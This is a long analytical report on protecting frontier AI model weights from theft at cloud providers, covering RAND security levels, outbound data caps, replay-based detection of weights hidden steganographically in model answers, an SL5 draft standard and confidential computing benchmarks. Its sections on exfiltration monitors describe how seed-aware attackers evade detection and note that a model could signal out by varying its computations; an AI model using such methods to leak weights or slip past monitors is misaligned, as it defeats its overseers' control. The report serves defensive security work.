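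SL3 requires an elite outside team to try to break in. The team needs substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as an insider. Other testers try to get into the buildings. A developer can arrange such tests for its own software, but it cannot lawfully attack a provider's management network without consent. The provider has to permit the test or pay for its own, and then share enough of the results for the developer to judge them. Otherwise, the developer will know little about the security of the provider's systems, however thoroughly it tests its own.

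Finally, SL3 requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. Encryption and a restricted network might count as two layers. But if the same administrator can both use the decryption keys and open the network, a thief needs only that administrator's account to get past both.

### How much time an egress limit buys

If these controls fail, a cap on outgoing data can still slow the thief down. RAND's 2024 study requires hardware to enforce such a cap only from SL4, but a provider can set a weaker one in its network software at lower levels. The experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use.

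The time needed to copy a model out is its file size divided by the maximum outbound transfer rate. The hypothetical model with a trillion weights is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

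At 10 gigabits per second, the thief would probably finish before anyone read the alert. A nine-day transfer gives a security team a realistic chance to notice it and cut it off, but only if someone is monitoring the network.

The provider should enforce the traffic limit with network equipment outside the servers that hold the weights, because an intruder who controls a server can change its settings. The developer should help set the limit, since it knows how much traffic its service normally produces. Sending weights to a new site would take days under a tight limit, so the two companies also need a procedure for these transfers. They could make an exception for approved destinations, with two-person approval, without lifting the limit for all traffic. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

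A separate cap on each site's outgoing traffic gives less protection when many sites hold the same model. If ten sites each have a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole model in about 22 hours instead of nine days. Someone therefore has to add up the outgoing traffic across sites, and when the sites belong to different providers, only the developer can do that.

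A busy site has a more basic problem, because the provider cannot set the limit below the rate needed to send customers their answers. A site that produces a million tokens per second and sends each one as a two-byte code would need 16 megabits per second, enough to carry the one-terabyte file out in about six days. If the site sends ordinary text, at about four bytes per token, the limit would have to be twice as high, enough to carry the file out in three days.

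This may explain part of the experts' disagreement. A cluster that only researchers use can have a very tight limit, while a popular public service cannot.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

A thief could use all of a busy site's allowance only by replacing customers' answers with pieces of the weights, and customers would quickly complain. A more careful thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in small changes to otherwise normal answers, a technique called steganography, and have an accomplice posing as a customer collect those answers.

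*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect the theft of model weights. The method relies on how a language model chooses words. The model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the prompt, the weights and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have chosen.

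In one common method, the software divides each token's score *l* by a setting called the temperature, *T*, adds a random number *g*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*Y*\* = argmax (*l*/*T* + *g*)

An honest server returns *Y*\*, but a server hiding data sometimes has to return a different token, because its choice of token encodes the data.

In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server then takes a random sample of the answers and repeats the calculation. Because it already has the finished text, it can check all the tokens in one pass instead of producing them one by one. According to the paper, this typically has three to ten times the throughput of generating text.

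Even an honest server does not always return the expected token. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which changes with how busy the service is. When two tokens have nearly equal totals, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could affect about 2 percent of tokens. If each of those positions leaves a choice between two tokens, a thief can hide roughly one bit in every 50 tokens while using only tokens that an honest server might have chosen.

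The researchers tested the method on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information to carry stolen data undetected. For a one-terabyte model at a site that sends out a terabyte a day, this would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. The 0.5 percent is an upper bound on what any hidden code could carry, so a real thief would probably need longer.

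The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper gives it as below 1 percent in the abstract and as 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. If a site checked a million tokens per second, a rate of 0.01 percent would produce 100 false alarms every second, and a rate of 1 percent would produce 10,000. Rinberg and colleagues leave each operator to decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm worth investigating.

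Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address that gap. They first tried a crude rule that raises an alarm at the first token in the 2025 method's most suspicious class. It flagged between 98 and 100 percent of honest streams of 250 answers and caught none of the streams in which a less informed attacker was hiding data. Rinberg and colleagues had not prescribed this rule, so the result is evidence against one use of their scores, not against replaying answers in general.

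The newer method collects evidence over many answers. Its monitor first learns from honest traffic how often an answer contains a mismatch that rounding cannot easily explain, because the two best tokens were not close. It starts with an evidence score of 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest answers, and *λ* determines how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor sets *λ* before it checks the answer. It keeps several such scores for different degrees of mismatch and averages them. The average is not expected to grow on honest traffic, so it rarely becomes large by chance. The monitor raises an alarm when the average reaches 200, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 percent, however long it runs. This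 limit holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used in the calibration.

The monitor caught every simulated attack on all four models when the attacker could not see the random numbers, typically after six to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could limit the changes to near-ties and was much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught every such attack that hid 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. The four models are far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers advise calibrating each deployment separately.

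These rates would still make a large theft very slow. At the hypothetical site generating a million tokens per second, 0.030 bits per token is about 30 kilobits per second, so copying one terabyte would take more than eight years. By then the model would be long out of date. A thief with access to ten such sites would need about ten months, so the number of copies matters here too. A real monitor could also check far more than 250 answers, but this would help only if the attack produced more mismatches than the monitor's baseline.

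Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a slow leak can still expose small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit decryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, which the site outputs in less than a hundredth of a second. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights from a badly protected backup would need only that key to decrypt them.

Checking answers also depends on conditions that the provider has to meet. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server is secure and that nobody can alter the logs, predict which answers the system will check, or send data out by another route. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it another target, though it can work almost entirely cut off from the internet. If the same administrators run both servers, one corrupt employee might be able to defeat the check. A developer that rents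 machines would do better to run the verification server itself, preferably in a different location, while the provider ensures that all traffic goes through the gateway.

The method does not stop a theft on its own. A security team can investigate suspicious answers after customers have received them, but this leaves time for some data to escape. Alternatively, the gateway can hold back each answer until the check is complete, which makes customers wait. The gateway could also slow down only the users or chips that produce unusually many suspicious tokens, which would affect fewer customers.

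### Where developers and providers stand

Published estimates of current security are vague and concern developers more than providers. In 2024, RAND reported that many of its experts believed many of RAND's measures, especially at the lower levels, had already been adopted by organizations, including some that do not develop frontier models. RAND's 2026 report on protecting research ideas described the lower-level measures for those ideas as close to industry practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Both statements are consistent with leading developers being at about SL2, but neither gives a measured level for any company.

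Jason Clinton's reply to Habryka's 2025 essay is more specific. He says Anthropic applies its ASL-3 standard in the cloud too. But ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, and meeting it is not the same as meeting RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Clinton knows far more about Anthropic's systems than Habryka, who had to reason from public information, but Clinton also has an interest in defending them.

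RAND made the clearest general judgment about providers in 2024, when it accepted standard cloud data centers as physically secure enough for both SL1 and SL2. That judgment doesn't cover administrator accounts or management networks, about which outsiders have much less information.

RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months, so a company that started when the 262 controls came out in August 2026 would finish between late February and late August 2027. This is a rough guide to when SL3 could become common. Some companies will have started earlier, because RAND published its first version of SL3 two years before. But for a hosted model, both the developer and the provider have to finish.

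## What more does it take to stop a state?

SL3 is designed for a thief with at most about $1 million and several months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes a far stronger attacker, the one at the top of RAND's scale. This attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and access that its state has built up over decades. The document is the first draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI developers, data center companies and government.

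The budget understates the difference. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but RAND pointed out in 2024 that a state keeps a stock of such flaws and reuses them, so each new operation costs it much less. A state can also use force, and RAND's list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services run such operations on their own soil. A provider with data centers in many countries could therefore face an attack from one of its host governments.

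RAND relies partly on redundancy. It calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may already have a way through some of them. For example, if an attacker had an even chance of getting past each layer, one attempt in four would get through two layers, and one in 256 would get through eight. This calculation fails if the layers share a weakness.

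### SL4 as an intermediate step

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups. The main change from SL3 is that companies have to use specialized hardware at the most critical points, instead of relying on software or general-purpose hardware. This hardware has to enforce the limit on outgoing data, protect the monitoring logs and handle every external connection, so that an intruder who controls a server cannot simply change a setting or erase the evidence. RAND also includes confidential computing at this level, and says SL4 may require changes to how companies set up data centers.

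Under the other additions, staff cannot bring devices near the equipment, and the company occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. The security team must have experience with intelligence agencies, be able to find previously unknown software flaws, and regularly try to steal the weights itself. One item familiar to cloud providers is FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's program for approving cloud services.

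SL4 allows for a public service. RAND's measures for it include checking a model's answers for signs of an attack and rewording them before sending them, which would make little sense if no outsider received any answers. A provider could therefore try to reach SL4 in some of the data centers that serve customers. But RAND expects SL4 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that require those sacrifices.

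Protecting a model's weights against most standard state operations would force a state to try harder to steal them. Even the top cyber nations, which carry out many standard operations a year, can manage only a handful of top-priority ones. The weights would therefore be safe from most states most of the time, unless one of them ranked the model among its few highest priorities.

Few companies seem to have come this far. In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4 (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies, but the estimate was informal, is now well over a year old, and covered developers rather than their cloud providers.

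### What the SL5 draft covers

The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most of the others to later versions. Contributors to the standard include the security chiefs of OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack, and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though being credited does not mean they endorse all of it.

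The draft applies to developing, training and internally using a model, but not to serving one to the public, and the network it describes has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer whose models do most of its AI research. They expect such a developer to earn more from using the models internally than from selling access. If they are wrong about that, their standard protects a smaller part of the business.

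### The air gap and the weight enclaves

The outermost barrier is an air gap, meaning the protected network has no connection to any outside network. The network may still span several sites, including offices. Two encryption devices from different manufacturers, connected in series, protect each link between sites, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software and human reviewers check it for malicious content, including text or images meant to manipulate an AI model.

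States have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's air-gapped uranium enrichment plant, and RAND cites press reports that it got in through hacked suppliers and with help from a Dutch mole. The draft therefore puts a second barrier around the weights, in addition to the air gap.

Inside the network, areas called weight enclaves are reserved for systems that need the weights to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. An enclave accepts only tested and cryptographically signed code, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. They do most of their work in the wider network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments. This lets research continue at a reasonable speed without exposing the weights to every new program.

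Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the outbound limit. A developer with one model in three buildings would therefore need three enclaves and have to carry the weights between them.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the outgoing data rate. The cap is meant to work even if nobody notices the theft, so it has to be low enough to stop an attacker who can keep copying for years. At 50 kilobits per second, a one-terabyte file would take about five years to copy. That rate allows roughly 3,000 tokens of output per second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular public service.

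Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to manage with so little capacity. The enclave could summarize results before sending them out, or send only the model's answer without its intermediate reasoning. A powerful model could also write a research plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. The approach depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output. The draft does not yet set a specific limit.

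Training methods are small enough to pass through the cap, so protecting them depends on the air gap around the wider network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly conclude that protecting research ideas at the higher levels requires increasingly isolated systems and facilities.

### Buildings, emissions and staff

Every part of the network must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone, a space that meets applicable parts of ICD 705. ICD 705 is the US intelligence directive for rooms that hold some of the government's most sensitive classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Inside, the space has no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how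 the site stores its secrets.

Electronic equipment can leak information even from a sealed room, because it gives off faint radio signals and its power use varies with the work it is doing. RAND cites experiments in which researchers recovered encryption keys from the electromagnetic emissions of PCs. The draft therefore requires radio shielding around the Red Zone and equipment to smooth the power supply. Such measures are known by the US government code name TEMPEST.

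Enclave systems that process the protected model also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. The racks provide a second barrier if the room's shielding fails. They could also stop an AI model from sending signals out by deliberately varying its computations. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

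The draft sorts employees into five levels by their access to the weights and other critical systems. Everyone fills out a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and those at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their references. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be there together. Two people must approve operations on the weights.

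Under these rules, a technician replacing a failed chip at a cloud provider's data center would need either the highest level of vetting or a constant escort, as would a visiting engineer from the cooling system's manufacturer. The provider could not send whoever was available from its regular maintenance staff, and it would need enough fully vetted people to cover nights, holidays and illness.

### Suppliers and lead times

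A state could also tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. The draft requires a list of suppliers, continuous assessment of their security, and contract terms that extend to their subcontractors. Staff inspect critical parts before use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They also test a sample of AI chips to check that the security features work. A sample can reveal a fault that affects a whole production run, but it could easily miss a few chips that someone altered for one customer.

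The chips take the longest to change. Their makers must build in security features before sending the finished design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues say these features take years to develop. A developer or provider that waits until it needs SL5 will have to use whatever chips are then on sale, and today's chips do not meet all the requirements.

Providers also have to make decisions about buildings early. The draft calls for engineers to include the shielding in the construction plans as far as possible, since adding it to a working data center would be difficult. Vetting also takes time because a company has to create the program and then get enough people through it. A provider that plans to open a site in 2029 therefore has to make most of these choices well before it knows which model will run there.

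### RAND's secure inference data center

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says it can, if users accept a very restricted service. The report proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models.

The design splits the system into isolated parts connected by data diodes, which are hardware links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An ordinary network connection carries data both ways, so an intruder who gets in can send a command and read the reply. With a diode, no reply can return over the same link.

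Diodes are simplest to use when no data has to leave. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an isolated AI terminal that receives broadcast data but has no path back to any outside network, because the user reads the answers on the device. A data center has to send its answers out, so it also needs an outbound path. A diode on that path controls the direction of the data but not the amount, and a thief could still try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers.

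RAND also relies on formal verification for the most important parts, including the rules for passing data between the separate areas. Engineers specify what a component should do and then prove mathematically that its design always does it, whereas testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. The proof applies only to the design and conditions the engineers described, so it would not rule out a chip secretly altered at the factory. Formal verification is also practical only for fairly simple components, so RAND recommends leaving out every unnecessary feature.

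The resulting site has little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND says these constraints limit its general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, starts from the losses that a site must prevent and reaches similar design choices. Its proposed data center operates intermittently, tolerates delays and has as few people on site as possible.

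In 2026, RAND said that companies could already build such a site with proven technologies. In 2024, it had said that no one could yet achieve SL5. Both statements can be true if the newer design succeeds by giving up features that a normal service needs, such as frequent updates and wide connectivity. The 2026 claim also covers only the technologies. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so nobody yet has evidence from a working site that the parts together can withstand a serious attack.

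### Why an ordinary cloud region is different

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one location for its customers. It differs from both designs in almost every way.

| | Ordinary cloud region | SL5 draft standard | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Many unrelated customers | One developer's staff and AI models | National security, emergency and pilot users |
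| Work | Whatever customers want to run | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Network | Open to the internet | No outside connection; encrypted links between its own sites | Little connectivity; one-way links |
| Software | Constant changes | Only tested and signed code near the weights | Fixed |
| People on site | Regular staff and contractors | Vetted pairs; an escort for everyone else | Restricted access |

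A cloud provider's many customers give an attacker a cheap way in, since a state can use a false name to rent machines in the same region as the weights. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a legal summary of a draft guideline from the standards agency NIST, lists other customers as a threat, along with insiders and a growing number of points to attack.

Software updates create a more direct conflict. An internet-connected service needs them quickly because criminals exploit known flaws, and SL3 requires very frequent updates. But each update also gives a state a chance to insert its own code through a supplier. A site with almost no outside connections can leave its software unchanged for longer because attackers have fewer ways to reach the flaws, while a normal cloud service has to accept one risk to reduce the other.

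Cloud companies also sell reliability, which SL5 ranks below security. RAND's 2024 list would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. It rules out any way to recover a lost encryption key. It also calls for inference to take a constant time, because differences in speed can reveal something about the computation. Customers would then wait as long for answers to short questions as to difficult ones.

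Adding sites and chip types gives attackers more targets. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that each type of chip has its own security design. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), limits its study of gaps in existing standards to training sites with one owner and one tenant. Most hosted models run inference under other ownership arrangements, which the paper says would make the problem much more complicated.

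### What a provider could sell separately

Applying these rules to a normal region would drive away most of its customers, but a provider could build a separate site for one developer or government agency. It already knows how to manage buildings, guards and power supplies, and could add a Red Zone, a hardware limit on outgoing data and a team of vetted staff who work only there. The largest cloud companies would have an advantage with chips. Amazon and Google develop their own and can plan the security features themselves, while a neocloud mostly has to buy what chipmakers offer.

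*SL5 Control Catalog* uses IL6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information, as its starting point for SL5. A provider that meets IL6 already has some of the procedures SL5 requires, but it would still have to do considerably more, since RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top secret information.

Comer and Young doubt that a provider can stop a state by adding controls to its usual general-purpose system, an approach they conclude has "limited upside". Their slides give little of the analysis behind this conclusion, but it fits RAND's preference for special-purpose systems. It suggests that a provider could reuse its experience and perhaps its land and power, but much less of its cloud software.

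Even a dedicated arrangement can be far from SL5. Anthropic's Project Rainier, for example, has chips in several data centers. Under the draft standard, each building that held the weights would be a separate enclave with no direct network link to the others, so training one model across all of them might be impossible or require new methods.

The most likely customers are therefore governments and developers that want to protect a model before release. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. He suggests these sites could handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, protect models that turn out to be dangerous after training. He wants government-owned sites to follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

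An emergency shelter would help only if nobody had already stolen the model. The reverse problem arises at release if a developer keeps a model at SL5 during internal use and then sells access to it through ordinary cloud regions, because a thief can steal one of the less secure copies. SL5 would then protect the model only until the public launch, unless the developer released a different, less capable model and kept the original for internal use.

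### Doubts about stopping a state

Vetting is one of the main uncertainties. Private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against this attacker. State laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely employers can monitor their staff. Relying on government clearances instead would be difficult. Thiergart argued in her talk that they take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. A provider with staff in several countries would face both the limits of private vetting and the difficulty of obtaining clearances.

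The draft also lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify its Red Zones. This avoids waiting for the government, but the certifier works for a company that wants the site to open. The task force lists the value of such certificates among its open questions.

The draft permits encrypted long-distance links between sites in the wider network, but leaves open whether even several encryption devices in series can keep out a state. If they can't, developers would have to depend much more on physical deliveries. That would be a particular problem for cloud providers, whose usual advantage is combining many distant sites into one service.

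A company also can't easily test the finished system. It can hire excellent hackers, but not 1,000 of them for several years with knowledge that only intelligence agencies have. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months to look for weaknesses. These attacks would be much more realistic than commercial tests, but they could still miss a method that only a foreign state knows. Foreign customers also might not welcome them.

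Some experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They may be right about an operation that lasts years, since the defenders have to keep every important protection working while the attacker needs only one way through. But a state can run only a few such operations at a time. If stealing a model requires one, the state has to give up another target or wait while newer models make this one less valuable.

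## Can a provider run a model without being able to read it?

A provider's administrators and technicians work closer to hosted weights than anyone else, and rules limiting what they may do work only if they follow them. Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. The processor runs a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware disables debugging tools inside the TEE and can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the code running there.

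The design in the 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic assumes an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. If the design works, a provider can run a model for years without seeing any of its weights. Whether it works depends largely on who controls the decryption keys and who can access the server's hardware.

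### How the weights reach a protected machine

The developer first encrypts the weights with a data key and uploads the encrypted file to the provider's storage. It then encrypts the data key with another key, which stays inside a key management service. The service therefore only has to unlock a small key, not a terabyte of weights. Loading the model takes six steps:

1. The provider's software starts a TEE on the host and puts a small loader program into it. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte. It does the same for the operating system and startup software underneath. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements.
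2. The host copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the TEE has the private key that decrypts it. The hardware puts the public key and the measurements into an attestation document and signs it.
4. The TEE sends this document and the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the program the developer approved.
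5. If everything matches, the service unlocks the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The TEE can reach the outside world only through the provider's programs, so they carry all these messages. They cannot decrypt the keys or weights inside the messages. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can let the provider inspect it.

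An attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. A bug in an approved loader could still leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the model developer and the cloud provider to be able to read the source code, and want proof that the finished program matches it. One way to prove this is a reproducible build, in which each company compiles the source code separately and checks that the results are identical.

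The developer also has to remove old loaders from the approved list. Otherwise, a thief could start a retired version with a known flaw, let it obtain the key legitimately, and then break in through the flaw.

### Who controls the keys

The easiest choice for the developer is the provider's own key service, which may already be able to check attestations from the provider's TEEs. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider then essentially has access to the keys and could bypass the rules for using them. An outsider who takes over the developer's administrator account could also change those rules to let themselves decrypt the stored file, without having to breach the TEE.

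A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines, possibly at a different provider. The developer then has to build and secure the service, and a mistake in checking attestations could give the key to a fake TEE.

The developer can also put the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. This is difficult with some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage for the key. The developer would have to keep a TEE running all the time or preserve the key another way.

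For especially dangerous models, the white paper suggests keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This would suit a model that runs on a few stable servers better than a popular service that starts new servers throughout the day.

Even the encrypted file needs guarding, since a thief can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

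A frontier model runs on AI chips, which are separate from the server's main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for protecting the weights on those chips.

In one design, the AI chip has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. The key can go straight to the chip, so the rest of the server only passes along data it cannot read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the chip and sends them across. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected main processor for their memory isolation and code checks. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore endanger a model that runs on an NVIDIA chip.

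The other design attaches an ordinary AI chip to a protected processor. The hardware may either let only the TEE use the chip or treat an entire virtual machine, including the chip, as the TEE. This works with chips that have no confidential computing features, but the weights travel from the processor to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". Protecting a whole virtual machine also means trusting its operating system and every service on it, any of which could have a flaw.

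Both designs leave the weights unencrypted in the AI chip's memory while the model runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's version controls which programs can read this memory but does not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights on every pass would slow the model too much. Someone who could read the memory chips directly would find usable weights. Reading them is probably harder than reading the server's main memory, because an AI chip's memory is in the same package as its processor, while main memory is in removable modules.

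### What the provider still has to guarantee

The developer still needs the provider to protect the hardware's signing keys, install security fixes and guard the building. The provider can also shut down the model or change the settings around it.

Outsiders can check some of these guarantees. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its virtual machines, so that its operators cannot access customers' machines, and it includes that promise in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the claim in 2023. NVIDIA's GPU security is harder to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM researchers, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult for researchers to inspect.

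Attestation also does not show where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected several products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

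Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design should offer some protection against simple redirection, because the key service encrypts the data key for the TEE that signed the attestation. But the developer cannot tell from the measurements whether that TEE is in a guarded data center or in a place a thief controls.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed AWS Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential VMs with Confidential Space, and Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs as the main cloud products. These products protect ordinary processors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have extended the protection to AI chips in different ways.

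Microsoft and Google use the protection built into NVIDIA's chips. In 2024, Microsoft's Azure began renting out virtual machines that combine a protected AMD processor with NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 chip. Google announced protected H100 machines for its container service in May 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

Amazon's approach is closer to the attached design. A Nitro Enclave gets processor cores and memory but no AI chip, so it can run a small language model but is impractical for a frontier one. For AI chips, Amazon relies on the wider Nitro System, and in 2025 it added attestation for whole virtual machines, including those with AI chips. A developer can check which software the machine started with but must trust Amazon's hardware and everything inside the virtual machine.

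There is less public evidence about Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses for much of its work. In November 2025, Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs its own Gemini models on TPUs in a protected environment. That suggests Google can include TPUs in such a system. But the service protects users' data, and Google is both developer and provider, so an outside developer would need a separate guarantee for its weights. For Trainium, the main public assurance is Amazon's promise that its operators cannot get into Nitro machines.

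Pattern Labs and Anthropic give only NVIDIA's H100 as an example of a chip with built-in protection. A developer that uses all three clouds therefore cannot assume that a security review of one covers the others.

### How much it slows a model down

Encryption and extra checks slow a model down, but recent measurements suggest the slowdown can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025) found that H100 chips produced 4 to 8 percent less output with the protection on. The loss shrank as the chips handled more requests at once or longer inputs. The researchers also ran Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights on protected Intel processors, without AI chips, and lost less than 10 percent of throughput.

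*EnclaveX* (2026) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H200, a later Hopper chip, with an additional attestation system that checks the code before the model starts. The model ran no slower than in an ordinary protected virtual machine, so such checks need not slow each answer.

The most detailed results for Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). In June 2026, they ran the same models on the same server, which had eight B200 chips, with the protection on and off.

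| Model | B200 chips | Requests at once | Conditions | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 64 | Standard software | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 64 | Standard software; a model type that avoids the main delay | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1 to 32 | Improved software | About zero |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 | 32 | Improved software, long answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Improved software, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
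| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 128 | Improved software, long answers | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Improved software, short answers | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 32 | Improved software, 4,000-token prompts | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 32 | Improved software, 32,000-token prompts | 1.9% |

The software matters so much because, with the protection on, each instruction from the processor to the chip passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. For a 9-billion-weight model handling eight requests at once, the processor sent about 185 instructions per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Most of this delay disappears if the software records the instructions once and lets the chip replay them as a group.

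Standard software can lose even more time when it copies each new token back to the processor. Normally the chip starts the next step during the copy, but with the protection on, it has to wait. This wait caused the 38.9 percent loss for Qwen3-8B. In other tests, a software change removed nearly all of this kind of delay.

A model spread over several chips slows down further because the chips encrypt the data they send each other. Encryption reduced the capacity of the links between chips by about 10 to 18 percent. How much that slows the model depends on how operators divide it among the chips. MiniMax-M2.7 slowed less on four chips than on eight, and the four chips still produced 94 percent as much output.

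Loading the model also takes longer with the protection on. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the processor to a chip at 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without the protection. At those speeds, a one-terabyte model spread evenly over eight chips that load at the same time would take between 12 and 36 seconds to transfer, instead of about two and a half. That could delay the start of a new server, but it would not affect answers once the model was running.

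Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting low numbers, though they also published unfavorable ones. They did not test whether the protection works, and they describe the chip's memory as encrypted, which conflicts with Jain and colleagues' description. Jain and colleagues put the usual delay from confidential computing at about 10 to 20 percent, based on earlier work, and use that figure to argue for their own alternative.

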